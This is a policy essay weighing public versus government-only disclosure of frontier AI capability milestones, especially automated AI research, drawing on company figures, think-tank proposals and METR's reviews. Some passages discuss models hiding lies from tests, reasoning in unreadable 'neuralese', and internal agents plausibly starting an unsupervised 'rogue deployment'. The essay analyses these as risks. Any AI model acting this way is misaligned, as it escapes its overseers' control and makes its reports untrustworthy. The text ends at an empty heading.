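# Who should be told when an AI developer reaches a major capability milestone: the public or only the government

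## What a capability milestone disclosure contains and who can receive it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A developer reaches a capability milestone when it finds that its most advanced system, released or not, has reached a defined level of ability, such as being able to break into well-defended computer networks or finish research tasks that take a skilled person several days. People who work on AI policy disagree about who should be told. Some favour public disclosure, which anyone may read, including rivals and foreign governments. Others favour government-only reporting, in which the developer reports to a public authority that must keep the report confidential.

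The most contested milestone concerns AI R&D automation, the share of AI research and engineering that AI systems do themselves, up to the whole of it. A system that does AI research can help to build its own successor, and the successor may be better at the research. How much faster this loop would make AI progress remains an open question. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. (The interviewers had invited 182 people and sought out some who had published on the subject, so this is no poll of the field.)

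### Why outsiders learn late

Companies use their models internally before they sell them. This use is called internal deployment, whether or not the model ever goes on sale. Some of the delay before release is ordinary caution. OpenAI, for example, reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before releasing GPT-4. During those months, outsiders have no model to test. Even after release, a public benchmark measures what a model can do on set problems, which is weak evidence of how much of the company's work it does.

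Some of the delay is deliberate. Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research ability for internal use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was competitive advantage. Ten researchers mentioned scarce computing power, which may be more valuable to a company for speeding up research than for serving customers. However, ten pointed out that these companies depend on investors' money and need products to justify the investment, and some expected insiders to leak or boast. "Internal" generally meant that a system was not on the market, though government agencies might still know about it.

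In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that the public hears of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. His estimate appears in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post that argues against secret development. He called it a guess and listed no cases to support it. GPT-4's six-month gap falls within the range. Later figures from OpenAI show that, until June 2026, the AI agents in its research organisation (models that carry out long tasks on their own) ran for less total time than the human staff worked. The agents then overtook the staff, and the public learned of this on 6 September, after a delay of about three months at most. These figures measure use rather than ability, so they support the guess only loosely.

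### Two statements from September 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September, introduced an R&D Automation Index for the company's model, Claude. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains the two most important levels. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", which means it does large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. On this scale, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

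Figures for how much of Anthropic's AI research AI does range from zero to over 90%, depending on the measure, and moving the threshold by one level changes the figure greatly. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described the 90% as the share of staff's work on which Claude collaborates, but by Raj's account it also includes work that Claude leads, which leaves about two-thirds at AL3 itself. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had used a different measure, reporting that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

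Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and called it a prototype. Anthropic's own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company concedes that an AI system is judging AI-generated work and that developers have no shared standard method. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without the Slack messages.

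OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, dated 6 September 2026, announced that, by its own measurements, the company now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set this target in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

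That definition contains no success rate, so a system that finishes one such task in three would meet it, as would one that finishes nine in ten. The words "under human direction" also matter, because over six months people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than a few days. Here too a model graded the work, since an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded. The post's most striking number, 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counts agents' running time. I think eWeek correctly reads it as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace.

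OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. A law that required developers to report "an automated research intern" would leave each developer to decide when it had one. The two companies' claims also can't be compared directly, because a threshold with no success rate can't be placed on a scale from AL0 to AL5. Both companies did volunteer their figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, observes that companies have no duty to disclose the vast majority of such information and so publish it in a limited way or not at all.

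### Five things to disclose

In March, staff at Larkfield, an invented AI developer, find that an unreleased system now does half of the company's research work. Larkfield counts a task as the system's work when the system completes most of it from a short instruction and a person only supervises. The company plans to sell a version of the system in September. Until then, it has five different things it could share.

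The smallest possible disclosure is that a developer has reached the milestone. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who disagreed with him about much else, proposed that the public be told this when a developer first observes a major new capability. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the capability, and a federal body could relay the news without naming the company.

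Test results are the evidence that the milestone was reached. For Larkfield they would include the count behind the word "half", how often people step in, and how far the internal system is ahead of the one on sale, a comparison that IFP also wants companies to share. Publishing results informs both rivals and the public. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the company's internal scores for how well its models predict the next piece of a text, and acknowledged that these show competitors more clearly where the company stands. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that the chart put an internal model ahead of the released ones.

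A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system will not cause serious harm in its intended use. Larkfield's would have to explain why a system that writes half of the company's research code could not insert something harmful into the next model undetected. Readers need the whole argument, not just the conclusion, to find its weak steps. For example, the evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the risks of automated R&D and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was partly because a staff survey had a small sample, and partly because the argument overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation.

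The method is the training recipe, data and algorithms Larkfield used to get the capability. Companies used to publish a fair amount of this. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail, according to IFP.

Access to the model means being able to run it, usually through an interface the developer monitors. It need not include the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without supervision. In 2025, Kokotajlo suggested giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use, while keeping the weights secure.

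### Six audiences

The regulator is the public authority that receives reports or tests models. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models, and the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' reports under state law. A regulator can ask questions that nobody else can. It can also drift towards serving the industry it oversees instead of the public, which political scientists call regulatory capture.

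The legislature is a separate audience because a confidential report to an agency may not reach the legislators who write laws and approve spending. According to the AI Futures Project post, the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress partly for fear that Congress would cut off its funding.

Appointed evaluators are outside experts whom the developer or the regulator selects. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Independent researchers are technically able people who work for neither the developer nor the regulator. Appointed evaluators may see far more than independent researchers do but be unable to share it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted the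 analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The last two audiences are rival companies and the general public. The table shows what each audience could do with each item if Larkfield disclosed it.

| Audience | Fact of the milestone | Test results | Safety case | Method | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Open an inquiry and ask for evidence | Compare them with other developers' filings | Question the argument; demand changes where the law allows | Judge how soon others could repeat the result | Run its own tests, if it has the staff |
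| Legislature | Call hearings | Decide where a legal threshold should lie | See which risks existing law misses | Very little | Ask an agency to test on its behalf |
| Appointed evaluators | Plan an investigation | Check the scoring against internal records | Test each step against confidential evidence | Look for faults that training may have introduced | Repeat the developer's tests and add new ones |
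| Independent researchers | Revise forecasts; change what they work on | Reanalyse the data and publish | Criticise the argument openly | Reproduce the work; study its safety | Search for failures that nobody had thought to test |
| Rival companies | Race harder, or propose a joint slowdown | See how far ahead or behind they are | Borrow safeguards; pick up hints about the system | Copy it | Train their own models on its answers |
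| General public | Press politicians; plan for work and schooling | Follow the trend, mostly through journalists | Hear the experts argue about it | Very little, apart from a few skilled misusers | Use the system, well or badly |

Larkfield cannot fill in these rows independently, because anything published is available to rivals the same day, and they will understand more of it than the general public will. A regulator's confidential file, however, reaches voters only if somebody decides to send it to them.

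The method column is the least disputed. Ball and Kokotajlo left the method out of their proposal, and IFP, which generally prefers public disclosure, accepts that some details of cutting-edge breakthroughs may be less suited to it. Test results and safety cases are harder to settle because a passage that lets a critic find a mistake may also help a competitor.

Larkfield could also tell the regulator in March and the public in June, after an embargo (a fixed delay before publication). It could publish the safety case in March with some passages redacted (removed). Or the regulator could combine Larkfield's filing with other developers' filings in an aggregate report that names none of them. These are all forms of tiered disclosure, in which different audiences receive different detail, or the same detail at different times. Larkfield's managers, and any legislator who wants to bind them,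 have to decide which of the five items each of the six audiences should receive, and when.

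## Why the public should be told

The fullest argument for telling the public comes from Kokotajlo's April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, but most of what he says also applies to a company that has automated much of its own research. The 2024 proposal that he and Ball published with the Foundation for American Innovation adds an account of what the public might do with the knowledge. Together they give an argument with five premises:

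1. A developer could automate its AI research in secret.
2. A few executives and officials would then make decisions that affect everyone.
3. Those people have interests of their own, and may err or abuse their position.
4. A public that knew could object, prepare and legislate.
5. Telling the public costs less than it appears to.

If these claims hold, a developer should tell the public when it reaches the milestone. Kokotajlo wrote that he was not confident in his argument and was even less confident in any particular set of policies.

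### 1. A developer could do it in secret

Kokotajlo argues that a frontier developer could keep a major capability milestone secret, despite employing thousands of people, because very few of them would know about it. He expects companies to divide their staff into silos, so that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff learn what the newest system can do. A project in which AI does the research also needs fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China. The leaders would have reason to keep quiet because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and opponents who might shut them down.

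Ball and Kokotajlo defended their proposal in late 2024 on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. The host, Nathan Labenz, had heard that employees at AI companies were learning of some research only when it was close to launch, and both guests had a similar impression. Ball guessed that only about 250 people in these companies really matter. This is hearsay, though from well-connected people.

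In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a public letter asking the US government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. According to IFP, the letter is based partly on the claim that these companies are close to fully automating their research, but gives no specific justification for that claim. Readers would learn that insiders were worried, but not what any particular system could do.

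One reader who commented on Kokotajlo's essay thought progress was predictable enough for outsiders to guess what a company several months ahead must have. Another expected investors and people in the industry to know roughly what was happening, while everyone else could dismiss the rumours as hype because no credible source had confirmed them. Kokotajlo says secrecy would fail if the training depended on something conspicuous, such as learning from millions of customers' conversations.

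Total secrecy therefore looks difficult. Several months without confirmed figures looks easy, and the rest of the argument needs no more than that.

Legal protection for whistleblowers might shorten those months. Labenz objected that a company willing to take large risks would first get rid of the employees most likely to speak. Ball admitted he was betting that many of the people who matter have integrity and that their employers can't do without them. Kokotajlo agreed that the protections could fail. In his later essay he added that a president the company had already confided in might see the whistleblower as a traitor.

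### 2. A few people would decide for everyone

Kokotajlo expects a few dozen people to check whether the newest systems are "aligned", meaning that they pursue the aims their makers intended. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and choose which concerns to act on.

He gives two examples of their decisions. Suppose the company finds its system lying in some situations. It could retrain the system until tests detect no more lies, but this might make the system either honest or better at hiding its lies. Or suppose researchers discover how to keep a system's reasoning readable, but at three times the computing cost for the same performance. The company would have to choose between a system it has good reason to think safe and one that costs a third as much, with competitors close behind.

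Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Some of its physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. After doing the calculations and debating them, they correctly concluded that the test was safe, so the episode is poor evidence that small secret groups decide badly. But Kokotajlo argues that an AI company would have a much weaker basis for such calculations, because nobody has laws of cognition that predict what goals a training process will produce.

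Whether such decisions would affect everyone depends on how much automation speeds up AI progress. IFP found limited evidence of a speed-up so far. Anthropic's benchmarking suggested that its Mythos models had started a new and steeper trend, but independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. IFP notes that even full automation might only keep the present trend going. In that case, the executives would be making the kind of decision they make now, and outsiders would soon be able to use most of the results. If progress became much faster, the gap between internal and public models could widen until one company had a large advantage in areas such as cyber operations.

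### 3. Those people could err or abuse their position

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for about two years and left in April 2024, having lost hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. His argument applies even if the people at AI companies mean well. On The Cognitive Revolution he said that incentives lead people to rationalise. People at a company racing to reach the market first have to tell themselves that winning is good for the world, so they will tend to underestimate the risks.

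Ball disagreed about the companies, which he thought were pretty responsible. He saw OpenAI's troubles as the growing pains of a young firm. But he also said that his hunch about OpenAI's culture should not settle how to approach the problem, and that even well-meaning executives have an incentive to treat alignment as something they can muddle through. Since Ball accepts this much despite being the more trusting of the two, it seems safe to say that insiders may err.

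The known lapses are small. Kokotajlo says OpenAI released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedure and told nobody, though he concedes that the release hurt no one. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had run any.

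Abuse is harder to assess because the serious cases are hypothetical. In Kokotajlo's most extreme case, leaders use AGI to take over the government. In a more ordinary one, executives who fear prosecution for earlier recklessness ask their AI how to avoid it. IFP calls the risks of concentrated power speculative, but lists companies that exploited private knowledge. Tobacco firms understood the harm of smoking better than the public did and set out to deceive people about it, and Purdue Pharma misled both regulators and the public about opioids. IFP picked these cases because they went badly, so they show that private knowledge can lead to abuse, but not how often it does.

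### 4. The public could object, prepare and legislate

If Larkfield, the invented developer, announced its milestone in March, people might not understand the announcement. Under the 2024 proposal, a developer would tell the public when it reached a threshold in its own safety plan. Ball's example was Anthropic moving from level 2 to level 3 on its scale of AI safety levels. That means nothing to people who don't know the scale, so Ball also wanted every developer to publish its plan. But publishing definitions may not be enough, as the imprecise press coverage of Anthropic's 90% figure suggests.

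Many people would also take Larkfield's announcement for marketing, because it has a product due in September. Neither the 2024 proposal nor Kokotajlo's essay directly answers this objection. The best reply they offer is the published safety case. On the podcast, Kokotajlo described how he hoped it would work: the public raises a worry, the company's press office asks the technical staff for an answer, the company publishes what they write, and critics expect more next time. A company that only wanted attention would be taking a risk by doing this, because outside experts could find the flaws in its argument.

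Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that companies should disclose capabilities closer to the time they notice them, so that the public has longer to prepare. It is clearer how to prepare for some capabilities than for others. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, biosecurity experts need to know so that they can work on defences. News that AI does half of a company's research is a more general warning that other capabilities may arrive sooner than people had planned for. It doesn't call for any particular defence, and is useful mainly to those who make long-term plans, such as legislators, investors and universities.

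Ball and Kokotajlo argue that democratic deliberation about AI is impossible when the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building. They think this ignorance could lead to "clueless laws" or to no law when the country needs one. Ball doubts that anyone can write good rules for the next few years, and hopes that better information will improve the incentives of companies and politicians without many rules. Kokotajlo, by contrast, wants the government to take more decisions out of the companies' hands, and expects that a public that has followed events will support more competent regulation.

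An informed public could also push for hasty laws. IFP, which favours publication, worries that a political backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. It reports that fourteen states are considering moratoriums and that New York has paused permits for the largest centres. Companies disclosed little about research automation during this time, so withholding information has not prevented such measures. Nobody knows whether fuller disclosure would calm people or alarm them further. The AI Futures Project essay gives no estimate of the chance that public pressure would do more harm than good to companies' spending on safety, but one reader put it at 2% to 20%.

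Another reader raised the more basic objection that knowing about a superhuman system gives the public no power over it. The reader argued that whoever sets the system's goals has the power, and that no existing process would let humanity as a whole take part. Kokotajlo concedes that the same small, biased group would still make the decisions, though with a wider range of people contributing to the discussion. He hopes that an informed society would be harder to take over, but doesn't say what its members would do to stop an attempt.

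### 5. The costs are smaller than they look

Kokotajlo used to oppose telling the public. He believed that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the winner would be someone who cut corners on safety or used AI aggressively to seize power. He also thought the way to keep AGI from bad people was for good people to build it first.

He gives several reasons for changing his mind. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces. He expects the Chinese government to find out by spying, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not. He thinks even good people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI gave them. He also thinks he had oversimplified openness as a choice between secrecy and giving everything away. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the systems can do, scientists can study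 them and criticise the safety case, and terrorists cannot get the weights.

Later events could most easily weaken his claim about racing. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have since said they would support managing the pace of AI development. If companies start to hold back, a rival's announcement could once again tempt them to speed up. Kokotajlo's argument that announcements are harmless would therefore be weakest during the coordinated slowdown he wants. But companies that had agreed to slow down would also want to know whether the others were keeping to the agreement.

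The point about spying applies to foreign governments but not to smaller American competitors, who could learn things from an announcement that they could not easily steal. Ball shared this concern, which is why the 2024 proposal does not call for disclosing the method.

In 2025, Kokotajlo called for much more than disclosure that a milestone had been reached. He wanted chief executives to promise publicly not to develop AGI in secret. Once a company's systems passed a set score, it would have to post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would also keep a safety case up to date, invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. He suggested achieving this through a mix of voluntary commitments, regulation and executive orders.

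### What the Institute for Progress wants published

In August 2026, IFP divided information about AI R&D automation into five categories. It wants companies to share most of this information with the public, but would legally require them to share only part of it.

| Information | Examples | Route IFP prefers |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Internal systems' performance on long or messy tasks; how much extra computing power improves a model | Voluntary |
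| Capabilities that matter for AI research | Scores for debugging code, designing experiments and managing research | Voluntary |
| The company's own automation | How often people review the AI's work; the gap between internal and public models; how the company divides its computing power | Voluntary |
| Risk management and incidents | The company's rules for handling the risks, what it does to follow them, and what went wrong | Law |
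| Model behaviour specifications | The document setting out the values and rules a model should follow | Law |

IFP makes a detailed case for publicity, but it would not require Larkfield to disclose its milestone, because the milestone would count as information about the company's own automation. Instead, IFP relies on employees to press their leaders for openness, and on industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to make openness normal again. As a precedent, it mentions Google's 2022 publication of detailed findings on how computing power, data and model design affect what a model can do.

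IFP considers the commercial and geopolitical drawbacks of disclosure manageable. It thinks most leading companies in the United States and China already understand the general technical measures. Facts about a particular company's automation are more sensitive, but IFP judges that the public interest in them outweighs this. It doesn't explain why it stops short of a legal duty to publish. The reason may be one of its general criteria for policy, which is to avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone could misuse. But voluntary publication conflicts with another criterion, which is to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, because a company that keeps silent can read everything its more open rivals publish.

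IFP wants Congress to act on risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and behaviour specifications. It believes bills already before Congress would achieve most of this, although behaviour specifications need a new one. The existing bills would make companies publish their risk frameworks, but incident reports would go to the government. One bill would also require a report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. This is close to a compulsory milestone report, but the public would not receive it.

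### What happened when American factories had to publish

Publication alone can sometimes change what companies do. The best-known example is the US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes it in detail. Every year, manufacturers must report on a standard form how much of each listed chemical each plant releases, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) puts the figures in a public database. Plants with fewer than ten full-time employees are exempt, as are plants that handle only small amounts of the chemicals (up to 25,000 pounds made or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in other ways). Most of the releases were legal, and the inventory set no limit on them.

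In 1985, Representative Henry Waxman estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as paranoia. The first total from the companies' own reports was 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller say these numbers added momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which makes the inventory a case of disclosure helping to produce a law.

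Investors also reacted to the data. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied the first release in June 1989. Newspapers were more likely to write about the pollution of firms with higher figures, and firms in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of the release. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, followed the firms whose share prices fell furthest, and Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, reports that these firms went on to cut their emissions the most.

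Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases fell by 46%. There is dispute over how much of this fall was real, and how much of the real part came from disclosure. Graham and Miller cite a study of reported waste between 1991 and 1994 which found that half of the reductions were "paper changes". For example, a plant could stop calling a process recycling, which it had to report, and call it in-process recovery, which it did not. Companies could also estimate their figures and choose the method. The study measured waste rather than releases, so one can't just halve the 46%. Some paper changes also pushed figures up. A new estimating method raised some paper mills' reported methanol emissions tenfold. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) presents a survey in which the Hampshire Research Institute telephoned plants and asked how much of their reported reductions came from changes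 in operations and how much from changes in production.

Other causes also contributed. Releases into the air fell by 61%, but the new law regulated them from 1990. Three pulp and paper plants accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to surface water. One of them closed, another cut production because demand was weak, and the third installed equipment under a settlement with the EPA. The timing gives more support to disclosure as a cause, since releases fell by 37% in the first five years and by only 10% in the next five. Executives who wanted to get off the published lists of top polluters looked for quick fixes, and EPA officials say companies made the cheap changes first.

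Cohen concludes that the inventory clearly improved firms' conduct, but he warns that nobody fully understands how, so one cannot assume that disclosure will work elsewhere. Shame is only one possible explanation. Research on other bad environmental news suggests that share prices fall because investors expect fines and clean-up costs.

The evidence on whether ordinary people can use such data is mixed. Cohen thought the data suited experts better than the average citizen because it gave the pounds released but not how dangerous they were. The economist Sanders found, contrary to earlier research, that additional data led households to revise their beliefs about local pollution. Intermediaries made the data easier to use. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could enter a zip code and see the polluters in their county. Almost at once,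 the president of the chemical manufacturers' association warned his members that they would have to make further cuts.

### How far a pollution figure resembles a milestone

Companies produce both the inventory figures and the research automation figures about themselves, often by a method of their own choosing, so there is a risk that either figure will change when the activity it measures has not. Larkfield could bring its figure below a reporting threshold by redefining what it means for a person only to supervise a task, without changing anything in the laboratory. The inventory at least had a standard form that let people compare plants, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no common measure of research automation.

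The largest difference is that a high pollution figure embarrasses a company, while a high automation figure may attract investors and recruits. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their automation figures. Corporate environmental managers told Cohen that they watched their competitors' disclosures closely to see who was leading and who was behind. AI executives would do the same, but catching up with the leader would mean automating faster.

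Timing also matters more for AI. The EPA took up to 18 months to release its data, which was slow for a neighbour deciding whether to worry about a factory. Information released that late would be useless for an AI capability that reaches the market within a year. Publishing only results may also protect trade secrets less than Ball and Kokotajlo hope. A company official told Cohen that he had used public data on emissions and permits to reconstruct his own firm's production process to within a few percentage points.

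The value of telling the public also depends on what people can do with the information. People who live near a factory can oppose its next permit. AI research doesn't give local residents a similar opening. They can oppose a company's data centres, but that opposition has grown mostly for reasons other than disclosure.

The AI figures most like pollution figures are counts of things going wrong, such as how often an internal system acted outside its instructions. Companies would want to lower those counts, and could do so by being more careful. The inventory is therefore a better argument for requiring companies to publish incidents than for requiring them to publish milestones. However, the bills that IFP endorses would send incident reports to the government, and the journalists, investors and neighbours who put pressure on the factories would not see them.

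## What independent researchers add and what they need to see

A law that required developers only to announce a milestone would inform the public but give independent researchers little to work with. If Larkfield announces that an AI system does half of its research, a citizen can respond by writing to a legislator or choosing a different degree. A researcher who wants to check the figure needs the list of tasks and the rule for counting them. To judge whether the system is safe, she also needs the safety case. If the safety case includes the claim that the system doesn't hide its mistakes, she probably needs to run the system to test it.

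Kokotajlo wanted researchers to have much more access. His proposal for the AI Futures Project would let ten thousand or more outsiders use a company's internal models for alignment research and for red teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave. He estimated that his measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into analysing safety cases, searching the models for misalignment and working on technical alignment problems. The essay doesn't show how he reached this estimate, but a headcount gives a figure within the range. He expects a few dozen insiders to do the checking, and ten thousand is about 330 times thirty. The headcount overstates the increase, though, because many of the outsiders would presumably have other jobs and they would lack the insiders' records.

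### The arithmetic of many reviewers

Suppose Larkfield's safety case contains one serious flaw, and each of n reviewers has a probability q of finding it. If they work independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 20 reviewers each have an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It takes 59 such reviewers to reach 95%, and after a few hundred, extra reviewers add almost nothing. Ten thousand reviewers would be useful mainly for flaws that are much harder to spot. If each reviewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the flaw, thirty insiders would find it about 0.3% of the time, while ten thousand outsiders would find it about 63% of the time.

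The formula assumes that reviewers are independent, but often they aren't. People who learned a field from the same few papers tend to share assumptions. If the 20 reviewers form four groups of five, and the members of each group either all find the flaw or all miss it, the chance that at least one reviewer finds it falls to 19%. Redaction affects every reviewer at once. If there is an even chance that the flaw is in a passage the company removed, 20 independent reviewers have a 32% chance of finding it, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 50%.

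Shared funding mostly affects what researchers say about what they find. If half of those who spot the flaw keep quiet, each for their own reasons, the chance that someone reports it is 40%. But if they all depend on the same company and would all keep quiet, hiring more of them doesn't help.

| Situation | 20 reviewers | 200 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64% | Over 99% |
| Groups of five who think alike | 19% | 87% |
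| Half of those who find the flaw keep quiet | 40% | 99% |
| Even chance that a redaction hides the flaw | 32% | 50% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Adding reviewers can make up for a good deal of like-mindedness and timidity, but not for a missing page. Larkfield's choice of what to remove could therefore matter more than how many people read the rest.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If each of ten thousand reviewers has a 5% chance of sending in a mistaken objection, Larkfield receives about 500 of them, and the few dozen insiders have to sort through and answer them. Kokotajlo's multiplier counts only the people who read a safety case, so it doesn't account for this work.

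### What outsiders did with published figures

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam examined a chart from OpenAI's September post that grouped research tasks by how long a person would need for them. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and that this length was little different in July from the first seven months of the year as a whole.

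Naam then compared this with benchmarks. METR had estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take a person three hours. Using a rule of thumb from Epoch AI, he extrapolated this to about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the 15 minutes he found in OpenAI's own research. He concluded that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the benchmarks suggest. He also noted that Anthropic's figures include no AL5 work.

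Naam concedes that the tasks differ, so the comparison isn't like for like. An agent taking a benchmark test also has nobody to help it, whereas a researcher at OpenAI may step in because she is impatient or has changed her mind about what she wants. An intervention therefore doesn't prove that the agent would have failed. To tell the cases apart, Naam would need records of why people stepped in. He says that he could be wrong and that the subject needs better data.

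In July, METR (2026) did a similar exercise with Anthropic's published figures on code to estimate "researcher uplift", or how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. In its simplest model, coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI raises code output eightfold. The uplift is then 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. These estimates assume that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, which is wrong if, for example, AI simply writes longer programs. METR judged that Anthropic's internal data could settle at least part of the doubt.

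METR has since used non-public data from Anthropic to study the same question, as Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in AI progress in late 2025, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But the analysis uses Anthropic's own index of AI capability, and readers can't see the data, so they largely have to guess how much to believe. Anyone with OpenAI's chart can check Naam's calculations, though he had much less data.

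Other people used the same OpenAI data as Naam. Theo Jaffee, for instance, noted that it shows AI has yet to fully automate even the smaller research tasks. His point adds little to Naam's evidence, because both would be wrong if OpenAI's AI classifier misjudged which tasks had succeeded. According to Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, but they relied on an economic model and on the rising cost of each unit of AI progress. Their agreement with Naam counts for more because a fault in OpenAI's classifier would not affect their reasoning.

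### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, such as how they use those models internally. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own without any human knowing, and that the agents plausibly had a reason to do so. Outsiders could hardly have reached this conclusion from published benchmarks, since it depends on unreleased models and on what each company lets them do.

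The METR staff member who ran the project described how this worked on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR first had to decide what its argument about risk would look like, then write questions to collect the information it needed. Each question needed an obvious link to misalignment. METR could ask, for example, whether any model was built to think in "neuralese", a form of reasoning that isn't in any human language. All four companies answered that none was. But METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have raised concerns that nobody at METR had thought of. A friend of the staff member compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

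METR's contacts at each company passed the answers to their superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them before METR received what the author calls "a Very Official Response". The companies could then redact anything they had shared. For months, until they had finished, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the information behind the report. A related exercise, METR's first attempt at red teaming from inside a company, involved a single employee, who for three weeks had to avoid revealing anything about it in meetings with his own manager.

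Once METR could talk to a wider range of peers, those peers raised many new considerations and ways of framing the problem. Planned Obsolescence doesn't list them, so readers can't tell whether they would have changed METR's conclusion. But they came too late to shape the questionnaire, because METR had written the questions and collected the answers months before.

This is one participant's account, and the author is attracted to the idea of publishing nearly all AI research. The companies might reply that careful answers are more reliable than quick ones, and that asking about everything in the training process means asking for trade secrets. But the author praises the contacts at the companies and blames the clearance process, which would have kept METR's colleagues out of the discussion for months even at a more cooperative company.

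Reviewing a finished document leaves less room for this problem, because the company has already set out its own argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report this way, using extra non-public material that Anthropic shared. It found, among other things, that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR wrote one review of the report as first received and another that took account of planned revisions, which it expected Anthropic to make in the public version. METR found the original argument inadequate, but its criticism seems to have improved the version the public read.

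### Six days at OpenAI

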